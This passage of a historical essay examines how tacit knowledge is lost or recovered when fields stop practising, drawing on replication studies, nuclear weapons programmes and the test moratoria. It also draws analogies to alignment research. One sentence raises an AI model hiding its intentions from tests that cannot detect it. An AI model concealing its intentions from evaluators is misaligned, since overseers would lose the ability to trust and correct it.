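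Such a record would help people reviving a field decide when to give up. Suppose, as a simplification, that each run is an independent attempt with a 1 in 165 chance of success for beginners and 1 in 7 for practised experimenters. Beginners would fail twenty times in a row about 89% of the time, so they would learn almost nothing from twenty failures. Practised experimenters would do so only about 5% of the time, so they would have good reason to suspect the crystal.

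The two totals also give a rough idea of how much practice could be lost in a hiatus. Recovery might take less than 1,320 hours, because successors, like later bomb-builders, would know from the start that success is possible. It might take more if they no longer have suitable equipment. The record would also not show them what to change on the twenty-first run.

Collins estimated that experimenters could report these figures briefly, but conceded that under existing conventions reporting them would look like weakness. He did not discuss alignment research, but applying his idea there would probably take little effort, because software can log every training run and test automatically. Researchers would still have to note which runs belonged to which attempt.

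### Shared protocols in biology

Later projects in biology tested written instructions on a larger scale. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. They could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments from the paper alone. They asked the original scientists for help and rated the responses as very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, they got no useful help or no reply. They also ran into missing data and protocols that needed changing once work began, and eventually repeated 50 of the experiments.

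This resembles Collins's finding about the TEA laser, in a much larger sample. But many of the missing details were things like catalogue numbers, cell densities or injection volumes, which the original scientists could easily have written down. The result therefore supports the economists' argument that much supposedly tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody bothered to record.

In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (Niepel, Hafner and colleagues, 2019), five research centres measured how strongly eight drugs slowed the growth of human breast cells. All five received identical samples of the cells, drugs and growth supplements, along with a detailed protocol. Their first estimates of the dose needed to halve the growth rate still differed by up to 200-fold.

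Comparing the centres' results did not reveal why they differed, so one centre studied the test itself. How people spread the cells across the plates and counted them had more effect than genetic differences between batches of cells, which the scientists had expected to matter. One centre had estimated the number of living cells from a chemical they contain instead of counting them under a microscope. The two methods gave similar answers for some drugs and very different ones for others. Another centre's image software had counted dead cells as living.

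Two years after the first measurements, a new technician with no experience of such tests reproduced the earlier results. The technician worked at the centre that had studied the procedure, where robots dispensed the drugs and washed the plates, so the result reflects both codification and black-boxing, and perhaps some help from colleagues. Differences between centres also shrank. For 90% of the drug doses measured, the standard error across centres was within about 2.5-fold. Niepel and colleagues estimate that making results reproducible adds about 20% to the cost of a large study like this.

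That is encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve a craft, but the people who wrote the original protocol had already thought it was detailed. They found the gaps because other centres tried to use it while everyone could still run more experiments. Three laboratories studying ageing in worms had a similar experience. They needed more than a year of pilot experiments and discussion "in excruciating detail" to almost eliminate systematic differences in their results, according to the University of Oregon's *UO's Phillips featured in Nature commentary and podcast*.

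### When nobody agrees on the right result

A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so it was clear who knew how to build one. Collins also studied early attempts to detect gravitational waves, where physicists had no such test. Joseph Weber claimed in the 1960s to have detected the waves, and others built detectors to check. If a detector found nothing, it could mean either that the waves were too weak to detect or that its builders lacked the skill.

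Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. Physicists need a good detector to learn whether gravitational waves are detectable. But they judge a detector by whether it gives the right result, and the right result depends on whether the waves are detectable. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2016) concludes that replication alone could not settle whether a disputed phenomenon was real.

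Physicists settled the dispute, but they needed other arguments to do it. Critics persuaded their colleagues that Weber had made mistakes in his statistics and his handling of data. Allan Franklin later wrote a critique called *How to Avoid the Experimenter's Regress*. It seemed to Collins that Franklin read him as claiming that Weber's critics were irrational and that replication is impossible. "I argue neither", Collins replied on a Cardiff University web page about his research.

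Pinch, in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a tension between Collins's two main ideas. Tacit knowledge appears to be something real that a person has or lacks, but in the experimenter's regress scientists decide partly by agreement who has it. The tension matters little for the laser, which either works or doesn't, but more for a lost skill whose results were always in dispute. Successors who failed to reproduce an old result would not know whether they lacked the skill or the result had been wrong. Some alignment research may be in this position, though Collins does not draw this inference. If a test finds no sign that a model is hiding its intentions, researchers may disagree about whether the model is honest or the test is poor.

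Coleen Murphy's group at Princeton reported in 2019 that roundworms exposed to a harmful bacterium learn to avoid it, and that up to four generations of their descendants avoid it too without ever encountering it. Gainey, Shubin and Hunter followed the published methods "with minor adjustments" and saw avoidance in the exposed worms and their offspring, but not in the next generation (*Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, 2025).

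Murphy's group replied in *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance* (2025). They consistently saw the effect in the later generation, so they reasoned that their conditions "must be distinct" from those that produce it only in the first two. As in the experimenter's regress, they inferred a difference in procedure from a difference in results. They also identified a specific difference between the tests. Theirs used sodium azide to paralyse each worm when it reached one of two spots of bacteria, which recorded its first choice. The other group usually cooled the plate after an hour to stop the worms moving, by which time a worm could have touched the harmful bacteria, learned to avoid them and moved away.

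That explanation can be checked without deciding whether avoidance is inherited. MacNeil (2025) explains in *Twists and turns in the story of learned avoidance* that worms that have never met the harmful bacterium are normally attracted to it. Murphy's group saw this attraction with azide but not with cooling, and Gainey and colleagues generally did not see it. But Gainey and colleagues used azide in a few tests and still found neither the attraction nor the inherited avoidance, so the difference in method may not explain everything.

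A third laboratory then tried to reproduce the result, in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It scored each test by subtracting the number of worms on the harmful bacteria from the number on the harmless ones and dividing by the total. Unexposed worms scored about −0.4, so roughly 70% chose the harmful bacteria. Exposed worms and the next two generations scored significantly higher in four rounds of experiments. Akinosho and colleagues concluded that the inheritance is real, though they could not definitively explain why the other laboratory had missed it.

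They had also changed the published method, using a different washing liquid and lowering the azide from 1 molar to 400 millimolar because the stronger dose paralysed worms before they could reach either spot. They still found the effect, but if they hadn't, critics could have blamed these changes.

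## Interviews with weapons designers and the record of how their skill spread

Weapons designers seldom disagree about whether a test explosion failed, though they may argue for years about why. MacKenzie and Spinardi could therefore study how people learned to build nuclear weapons without first settling who had succeeded. They drew on the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with designers, and the record of the countries that later built their own weapons.

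### Wartime Los Alamos

The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected most of the trouble to come from producing the nuclear material. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that designing a bomb looked so simple that the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory. In May 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The experimental physicist John Manley drew up the first plans that autumn, with room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Oppenheimer enlarged them only slightly. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, nearly 80 times the number Manley had planned for.

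Much of the extra work was practical. By April 1943, physicists understood the principle well enough to teach it to recruits in five lectures. But the staff had expected to buy some components from the armed forces, found that nobody made suitable ones, and had to design their own. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were used to handling tiny samples. When the work moved into a branch of physics that few of the staff knew well, their first efforts were too formal and mathematical. They reportedly got most of their intuition from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with long experience of the subject.

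Taylor's contribution looks like tacit knowledge, but the growth in staff is harder to interpret. Some of those 3,000 people were there because managers had decided to purify material on site. In 1944, the laboratory had to abandon one of its designs after an unexpected measurement, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning. That measurement was new explicit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that the physicists might have lacked only explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They thought the history suggested otherwise, but said so tentatively, because the historians they relied on had not been asking about tacit knowledge. A safer conclusion is that very able people who understood the theory greatly underestimated the work of applying it.

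### What the designers said

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff, mostly from Los Alamos and from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. The interviewers had no security clearance and discussed only unclassified matters, so they asked how designers worked rather than about the designs themselves.

Designers still relied on craft, even though they had always had access to the fastest computers and used programs, which they called codes, of between 100,000 and a million lines. They said that no code could predict the result of a test from basic physics alone. They adjusted their codes to match earlier tests, and sometimes a code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why. They considered a new prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it.

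The designers said they filled this gap with judgement, meaning a feel for what would work and which parts of a code to trust. A newcomer with the right background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s total at about seventy. The drop from that peak was over a third by the first count and about an eighth by the second, and it happened while both laboratories were still designing weapons.

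Senior designers passed on their judgement by working alongside younger ones, but some of that judgement was collective. Colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a test, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to their proposals. A laboratory could keep several of its best designers and still lose this way of catching their mistakes.

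Another designer had tried and failed to put everything into a classified textbook. "It's too dynamic", he told MacKenzie and Spinardi. They took this as evidence of tacit knowledge. The remark fits the economists' view equally well, since a textbook takes more work to write when its contents keep changing. If work in the field had stopped, its knowledge would have stopped changing and he might have finished the book, but he would have had no new tests to check it against and no apprentices to tell him which chapters were unclear.

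Manufacturing also relied on knowledge that the specifications left out. Production plants sent Livermore's designers between 150 and 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a slightly nicked or scratched part mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote someone in the weapons programme who wrote that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication, and that people in the plants learned to bridge the gaps.

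The designers had reasons to emphasise their own judgement. Governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and many designers who opposed one could strengthen their case by saying that good judgement depends on testing. An elite group whose jobs are at risk may also like to think it is irreplaceable. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised both points themselves, but replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the computing specialists argue that explicit knowledge was enough, although doing so would have made their own work look more important.

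Those checks make it unlikely that the designers invented their whole account. However, most of the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error. Designers accepted that basic weapons were more forgiving, so the interviews are good evidence about expert work but poor evidence about how much skill a beginner would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not discuss AI, but the same caution would apply to alignment researchers who say that nobody could write down or automate what they do, because they also have jobs to protect and mostly know the difficult work in their field.

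### Trying to copy a known design

If a detailed description were enough, a country that had one should have been able to build a bomb much faster than the Americans did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the programmes whose histories were best known. The staff figures cover different kinds of work, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Country | Work began | First test | Approximate years | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design | Staff |
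|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No | About 3,000 technical staff at Los Alamos |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes | Many times the 70 that the lead designer first requested |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | More than 1,000 on weapons work, excluding industrial staff |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it | More than 750 in 1957, then three times as many within two years |
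| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it | Several hundred thousand across the whole effort |

The Soviet team had a description and a fairly detailed diagram of an American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, was already developing his own bomb but decided that copying the American one would be safer. He had to justify his request for 70 people, and he eventually needed far more. His scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer took charge of it. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work".

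Khariton had an obvious reason to play down what his team owed to a spy. The spy's information saved some effort, because it gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Still, the Soviet project took slightly longer than the American one, even with Stalin's full support and a description of a working bomb.

Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory and hoped to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". They could list the components and explain the principle, but they knew much less about how to make the parts, because between them they had not worked on everything. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment had allowed for fewer than 400 staff, including those working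 on reactors. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The team also changed the design partway through because of a safety concern, so it never built the intended copy.

The British case does not fit the thesis well. If missing tacit knowledge had been the main obstacle, Britain's veterans should have given it an advantage over the Soviet Union, which had none, yet Britain took a year longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi give other reasons for the delay. Britain had less money for producing material, and other government bodies were slow to release skilled staff. The team also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results, which were explicit knowledge and could have been supplied on paper, were still in America.

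Livermore offers a different comparison because it had access to the documents at Los Alamos and to American stocks of nuclear material when it opened in September 1952, but few of its staff had designed weapons before. Bad relations between the two laboratories also made it difficult for them to work together. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, one of which left the tower under the device standing. A third test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

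Livermore's failures show little about whether it could have copied a Los Alamos bomb, because it had deliberately tried something different, though people often cite them as proof that documents are not enough. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged as evidence against a strong version of their view. Perhaps those countries took more care because a failure would have been so expensive.

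Pakistan may be a better case. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, and the Pakistanis still needed several years to master an important part of it. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". But this evidence comes from a few officials talking about a secret programme.

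A more general weakness of the timings is that every project except Livermore had to produce its own material while it worked on the design, and the production usually took far more people and money. Nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Governments also differed in how urgently they wanted the weapon and how much they were prepared to spend. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refused to conclude that designing a bomb takes any particular number of months or years. The record fits their claim that later builders had to redo much of the work, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

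Hydrogen bombs followed a different pattern. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, while France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi inferred that this second step depends less on tacit knowledge, and their interviewees were also more confident about it. But later countries also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had seriously doubted. Knowing that another country had succeeded mattered for the atomic bomb too. Many French officials had thought that only a superpower could build one until Britain did so in 1952.

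### Whether equipment can replace skill

A country starting today can buy equipment that the first programmes had to invent, so the timings from the 1940s and 1950s may be a poor guide to how long a programme would take now. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Dennis gives an example from biology of skill being built into equipment. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. Similarly, in the 1930s, even an outstanding physicist who wanted to build a particle accelerator hired a graduate of the Berkeley laboratory that had invented it. Firms now sell accelerators to industry.

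MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that buying equipment makes weapons work easier, but doubted that it removes the need for skill. They used Iraq as their test because international inspectors had examined its nuclear programme closely after the 1991 Gulf War. The programme began in the mid-1970s and had high priority, plenty of money and a relatively large scientific workforce. Its staff searched the literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs, and bought much of the specialised equipment they wanted from Western companies. By 1991 they had produced at least five designs, each better than the last according to an American designer, but no final practical one. One assessment identified the lack of skilled people as the programme's critical weakness.

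Iraq's failure to build a nuclear weapon had too many possible causes to show how much a lack of tacit knowledge mattered. An Israeli air raid in 1981 destroyed its reactor project and forced Iraq to pursue a more difficult route to nuclear material. Foreign governments intercepted some of its purchases, and then a war ended the programme. Experts also disagreed about how close Iraq had come to a weapon. The case shows that some fifteen years of money, documents and imported machinery were not enough, at least for a country under that much pressure.

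Libya tried to buy even more of the work ready-made. A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and then sold the technology abroad, apparently promised Libya a complete production system. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and points out that the country would have depended on its supplier for all the necessary skills. Black-boxing often creates this dependence, because whoever makes and repairs the machine still needs the skill. After a long hiatus in a field, people could still buy ordinary computers, because many other industries use them, but a machine used only in that field might have disappeared.

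### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began an experiment to test whether capable outsiders could design a nuclear weapon from public information. It recruited David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished doctorates in physics and knew nothing about weapons design. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers but not classified documents. The experiment, named after the unknown "Nth" country that might next build a bomb, was meant to last one year but took three. In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, the physicists submitted a final design for a hypothetical test, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

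The laboratory's managers worried about unintended hints, so they let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, where no one could see "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". But the physicists did get some help. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that when they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous weapons designers calculated what would have happened. A real country would have needed the staff and equipment to run the experiments.

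The experiment was officially a success, and a State Department notice from the time called the design "workable". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, had told them the design would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. Nautilus concludes that a lack of scientific know-how was not what stopped countries from building weapons.

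The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, disputed this reading. Government reviewers had removed the passages that would show whether the design worked. In the remaining text, two laboratory critics reported that their calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers, and wrote that confidence in the predicted result seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein thought that American and Soviet designers trusted their weapons because they had run thousands of tests, and that three newcomers could not replace those tests with calculations. He also stressed that the three physicists had designed a bomb but had not built one.

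Wellerstein wrote that Dobson's recollection was the only evidence of success. That now looks too strong. Frank called the experiment a success in his introduction to the physicists' briefings, which is among the documents the National Security Archive published in 2025. But reviewers removed the details there too, so outsiders still cannot tell what he meant by success. Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore had chosen people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

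If the official verdict is roughly right, Oppenheimer's 1942 guess was less foolish than it looks. A handful of people could solve the theoretical problems, at least once they knew that a solution existed and had twenty years of literature on reactors and explosives to read. The other 3,000 people at Los Alamos were needed for everything else. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a few talented outsiders could recover a design on paper after a hiatus, as long as work in neighbouring sciences had continued. It provides very little evidence about whether they could make the device or know that it would work. The difference between designing a device and making one that is known to work might matter even more in alignment research, although no source here draws the comparison. Alignment researchers often need to know whether a method has made a model safe, and a plausible method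 that nobody can check would not help much.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a cruder weapon might not need so much skill. The well-documented programmes all wanted an arsenal, so they may have worked harder than a group would need to if it wanted only one device and cared little how well it performed. No such group is known to have tried, but Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that one could succeed if it obtained the fissile material. He later co-wrote a less alarming analysis that gave more weight to the skills the group would need.

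### Technology, skill or management

More recent studies of nuclear proliferation have also questioned how much technical difficulty holds countries back. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium, across twenty countries and concludes that nearly any state could develop a basic version without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp as finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". The technology had stayed much the same for decades while the general abilities of states had grown.

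Kemp's evidence is about producing material, not designing weapons, but it still seriously challenges the idea that lost skill would be hard to replace. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, uses some of the same history to argue that tacit knowledge remains a barrier. The centrifuge plans that Khan brought to Pakistan from a European company were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan took about six years to complete its design, while by Kemp's estimate countries that developed simpler centrifuges on their own took an average of two.

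Both scholars could be right. Pakistan was working on a more complicated machine, so the two figures reflect more than the difficulty of copying. But they suggest that plans can be a poor substitute for the people who drew them, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, and that starting again can be fairly quick if a simpler design is enough. On those figures, losing an old skill might delay a competent country by two years, which would count as uninvention but would reassure few people.

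Kemp thinks the remaining difficulty is organisational. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that "States must know how to run a research and development program", and named Libya and possibly Iraq as countries held back by their own institutions. The political scientist Jacques Hymans gives a fuller version of this explanation in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*. At least half of the weapons projects that states launched after 1970 failed for good, and even the successful ones generally took far longer than expected. Hymans blames rulers who interfered with their scientists and engineers and destroyed their sense of professionalism. He contrasts these cases with China, where a gifted manager was free to organise the work.

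According to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of the book, this manager got China to a successful test in about five years. MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates give nine years for the same programme. The two sources presumably count from different starting dates, and the discrepancy is another reason not to rely too heavily on these durations.

Bad management, rather than missing skill, could explain Iraq's failure to build a nuclear weapon, a case that Hymans discusses, as do MacKenzie and Spinardi. The two explanations are difficult to separate because engineers learn by trying things, admitting what went wrong and staying long enough to train others, and they can do none of this well under a ruler who punishes failure. A well-run project with inexperienced staff would help to tell the explanations apart, and China's comes closest. Its designers had no direct experience of an earlier weapons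 programme, and they succeeded, but they had to work through much the same practical problems as everyone else.

States can also gain experience without hiring weapons designers. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They trained their own scientists, often by sending some of the first generation to civilian nuclear laboratories abroad. South Africa did this in the 1960s, and at least one of the people it sent to the United States later headed its Atomic Energy Board. This supports both MacKenzie and Spinardi's emphasis on personal contact and their concession that neighbouring fields would preserve some of the skill.

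Carrigan also described how Iranian engineers kept losing centrifuges until they traced the problem to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. The engineers probably lost weeks. Ahmad Shariati objected, in Physics Today's *Constraining potential bomb builders*, that by publishing the solution she had made tacit knowledge explicit. He was right, and anyone who reads her article can now avoid that mistake. But the Iranians already had plenty of written information, and it had not included this detail. In her reply under the same title, Carrigan (2008) wrote that a determined state will find ways to get both kinds.

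Dennis takes a middle position that fits most of this evidence. He expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not to stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which is close to MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison with friction. His position leaves open whether the delay would be months or decades.

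Israel has since tried to cause such a delay by force. It killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, according to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* argues that in such a secretive programme, probably only a few people knew how all the parts fit together. An article from Georgia Tech says thousands more scientists may be working in Iran. Both claims can be true, because a country can have thousands of competent specialists and very few who understand the whole project. Al Majalla expects the killings to delay Iran by years but not to uninvent anything, since surviving scientists can still teach their successors and Russia could supply outside expertise.

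## What happened in fields that stopped practising

No state has closed a large nuclear weapons programme and then tried to restart it two generations later, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis has not been tested directly. But several fields have stopped part of their work for periods ranging from three years to more than thirty, and their experience gives some idea of what a full hiatus would do.

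Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on declining technologies. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology but the equipment, skills and organisations remain, so starting again can be straightforward. In strong decline, the materials no longer exist or the skilled people have gone, and anyone reviving the technology has only fragments to work from. A field can move from weak to strong decline without anyone deciding that it should.

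Interruptions are an imperfect test of whether tacit knowledge is lost when practice stops, because a field usually stops when its sponsors lose interest. A shortage of money would then slow the recovery even if nobody had forgotten anything.

### The test moratorium of 1958

President Eisenhower said that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October 1958 if the Soviet Union began talks on inspection, according to Time's *The Atom*. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The American laboratories stayed open, kept most of their staff and continued to design weapons on computers, but they could no longer explode a weapon to check their predictions of its behaviour.

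Older staff interviewed in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* said that people came to trust the computer programs more during the pause. Some senior designers left near the end, which made the problem worse. One interviewee recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left", and another said that people began to lose touch with reality.

That confidence collapsed after testing resumed. Designers had used their models to estimate how one kind of ageing would affect stored weapons, and the laboratories commissioned an underground test to check. The test showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in service.

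Designers became more confident in their judgement during the moratorium, when they could not test their work. Physics Today (1983) published an argument for the opposite effect, that without tests to remind experts of their mistakes, confidence in their judgement would justifiably erode. To see why confidence grew, suppose a designer's predictions are badly wrong one time in ten. While tests continue, the designer and colleagues hear about those mistakes. When the tests stop, the designer makes just as many but hears about none, so after three years the most recent part of the record shows no mistakes.

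So people can lose the ability to judge their own work without noticing, and asking them whether they can still judge it well will not reveal the problem. I infer that the same could happen in AI safety. A team that stopped checking its safety tests against how models behave in use would find no errors in those tests, and might conclude that the tests work.

The moratorium is better evidence of overconfidence than of forgetting. Designers may have understood this kind of ageing no better in 1958 than in 1961, in which case the later test exposed something they had never known. The recollections also date from about thirty years afterwards and come from a few people, many of whom thought weapons designers needed tests.

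The same caution applies to the best-known estimate of how quickly designers lose their judgement. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, wrote that it might take as little as three to five years without tests, "as we found" during the moratorium. They were Livermore managers arguing against further limits on testing. They also reported that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed later tests to resolve a problem, and that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. If so, about a quarter of all designs had a fault that people found only because they were still testing. But they also wrote that experienced staff had fixed most problems in the arsenal without a test.

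The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the Soviet Union resuming its own, and in April 1962 began a large series in the Pacific. Time reported that the task force had 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships. Its scientific director, William Ogle, said that the preparations normally took two years and that his staff were cutting corners on organisation and bookkeeping, though not on safety. This was weak decline, since after a three-year gap, with most of the experienced people still available, the country could recover in months by spending heavily and accepting some disorder.

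### American laboratories after 1992

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Weapons design had already been shrinking for years, with tests falling from nearly a hundred in 1962 to fewer than twenty a year in the 1980s. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, described the change in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005) as "scientific involution". He adapted the term from Clifford Geertz's work on Javanese rice farmers, who put ever more labour into refining the same way of farming. The first generation of designers had invented the field. The second served long apprenticeships to make smaller improvements, and the third arrived as testing ended.

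In *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2015), Gusterson describes how nuclear testing ended. In May 1993, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the laboratory directors to argue for a final round of tests in front of three physicists who favoured a ban. Gusterson interviewed ten of the people present. Their accounts differ, but they all agree that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without testing if the laboratories received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

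The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, began at $4.5 billion a year and had grown to more than $8 billion by 2015. It paid for supercomputers, a machine that takes X-ray images of mock weapon parts, and the world's most powerful laser. The laboratories also used it to recruit and train a new generation. The anthropologist Joseph Masco, whose book is discussed in Foreign Policy In Focus, wrote that the original hope had been to freeze both the bombs and their makers' knowledge at 1992 levels.

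People inside the laboratories doubted this would work. In 1993, Los Alamos asked 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future. According to MacKenzie, one of them feared that far too many people would be willing to certify weapons "based on very little data", and another thought people would be especially willing to certify their own designs. Someone proposed that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design weapons, and the record shows no dissent.

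Within a decade, Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to saying it could manage without them. Gusterson thinks it adapted well. Designers had served their apprenticeships and earned their rank through tests, and the new experiments gave them another way to do both. On his last visit before writing, designers told him they had great confidence in the weapons, partly because the experiments matched their computer codes and partly because designers agreed with one another.

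Agreement among designers is weak evidence, since they had probably agreed in 1960 too. A retired designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgement. The experiments are better evidence, partly because some went badly. According to a 2012 government report, experiments on the new laser were releasing less energy than the codes predicted. The laser also missed its 2012 target of getting more energy out of a sample of fuel than it put in, and did not reach it until December 2022. Young designers could learn from these failures that they were wrong, which nobody could learn about a whole weapon during the moratorium. But skill at predicting laser experiments may not carry over to predicting how a weapon will behave.

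Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who disagreed with the laboratory's case for testing, proposed a cheaper plan: replacing old weapons with identical copies of tested designs. Miller and colleagues had already argued that nobody can make an exact copy, because suppliers close, materials change and new workers do things differently. Two types of weapon that had recently gone into production had performed below prediction, and designers with plenty of test experience could not explain why. Kidder's plan would have required less judgement from designers but more skill from factory workers, and several of the factories were closing.

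### Knowledge that lies between specialties

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, reconsidered the uninvention thesis in 2007. MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated on designers, but Sims found that the skill was spread over many specialties, so the end of testing affected them differently. Some groups could carry on with their own work, but the relations between groups decayed because they no longer had a shared project that required them to work together.

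Sims called what they had lost transactional knowledge, which is what people in one specialty need to know to get work done with people in another. For example, a designer should know which machinist to ask, how much detail to put in the request, and whether "difficult" means a week's delay or that the part is impossible, but need not know how to machine the part. Neither could write down much of this alone, because it concerns how each responds to the other. It can disappear while both remain excellent at their own jobs.

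Several groups at the laboratory learned to work together again when a new project needed them all. Meanwhile, the ageing weapons had created a specialty that hardly existed before, the study of how old components change. Sims concluded that the laboratory's knowledge had mostly changed form rather than disappeared, but that uninvention would still follow if the whole enterprise closed.

Sims worked for one of the laboratories he was assessing, which by then depended on the claim that its staff remained competent without tests. Still, his account explains why the decline was less severe than the 1993 meeting had feared. The groups could relearn how to deal with one another because all of them still existed. After a full closure, successors would have to rebuild every specialty and the relations between them at the same time.

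In a later paper (2012), which Ritchie summarises, Sims and Christopher Henke describe the stewardship programme as "sociotechnical repair" of three kinds. Officials gave the laboratories a new purpose to talk about, rebuilt their equipment, and reorganised how staff produced knowledge around simulation. Sims and Henke stress how much effort it took just to keep the weapons almost unchanged. Ritchie argues that a government that has decided to give up its weapons would probably find it hard to keep a dormant complex ready for use, since even a rich government that wants to keep its weapons has to spend so much to stop the complex from falling apart.

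Ritchie supports this with evidence from the 1990s, when nuclear weapons lost their priority in Washington and the weapons complex began to decay without anyone ordering it. Officers saw less reason to pursue a nuclear career, senior officials stopped paying attention, factories closed over safety problems, and Congress commissioned repeated studies of the loss of expertise. Ritchie does not think disarmament can ever be completely irreversible, because a determined state could probably rebuild its weapons if it ignored the time and cost. Governments can make rebuilding harder by dismantling the institutions as well as the bombs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for instance, the United States helped pay for science centres in Moscow and Kyiv that gave former weapons scientists civilian work. This work made them less likely to sell their skills abroad, though it probably also kept some of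 those skills in practice.

### Whether the United States could test again

The government tried to preserve its ability to test. From 1993 it required the laboratories to be ready to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of an order. The laboratories assigned staff to the test site, ran exercises, and kept a list of retirees who could help.

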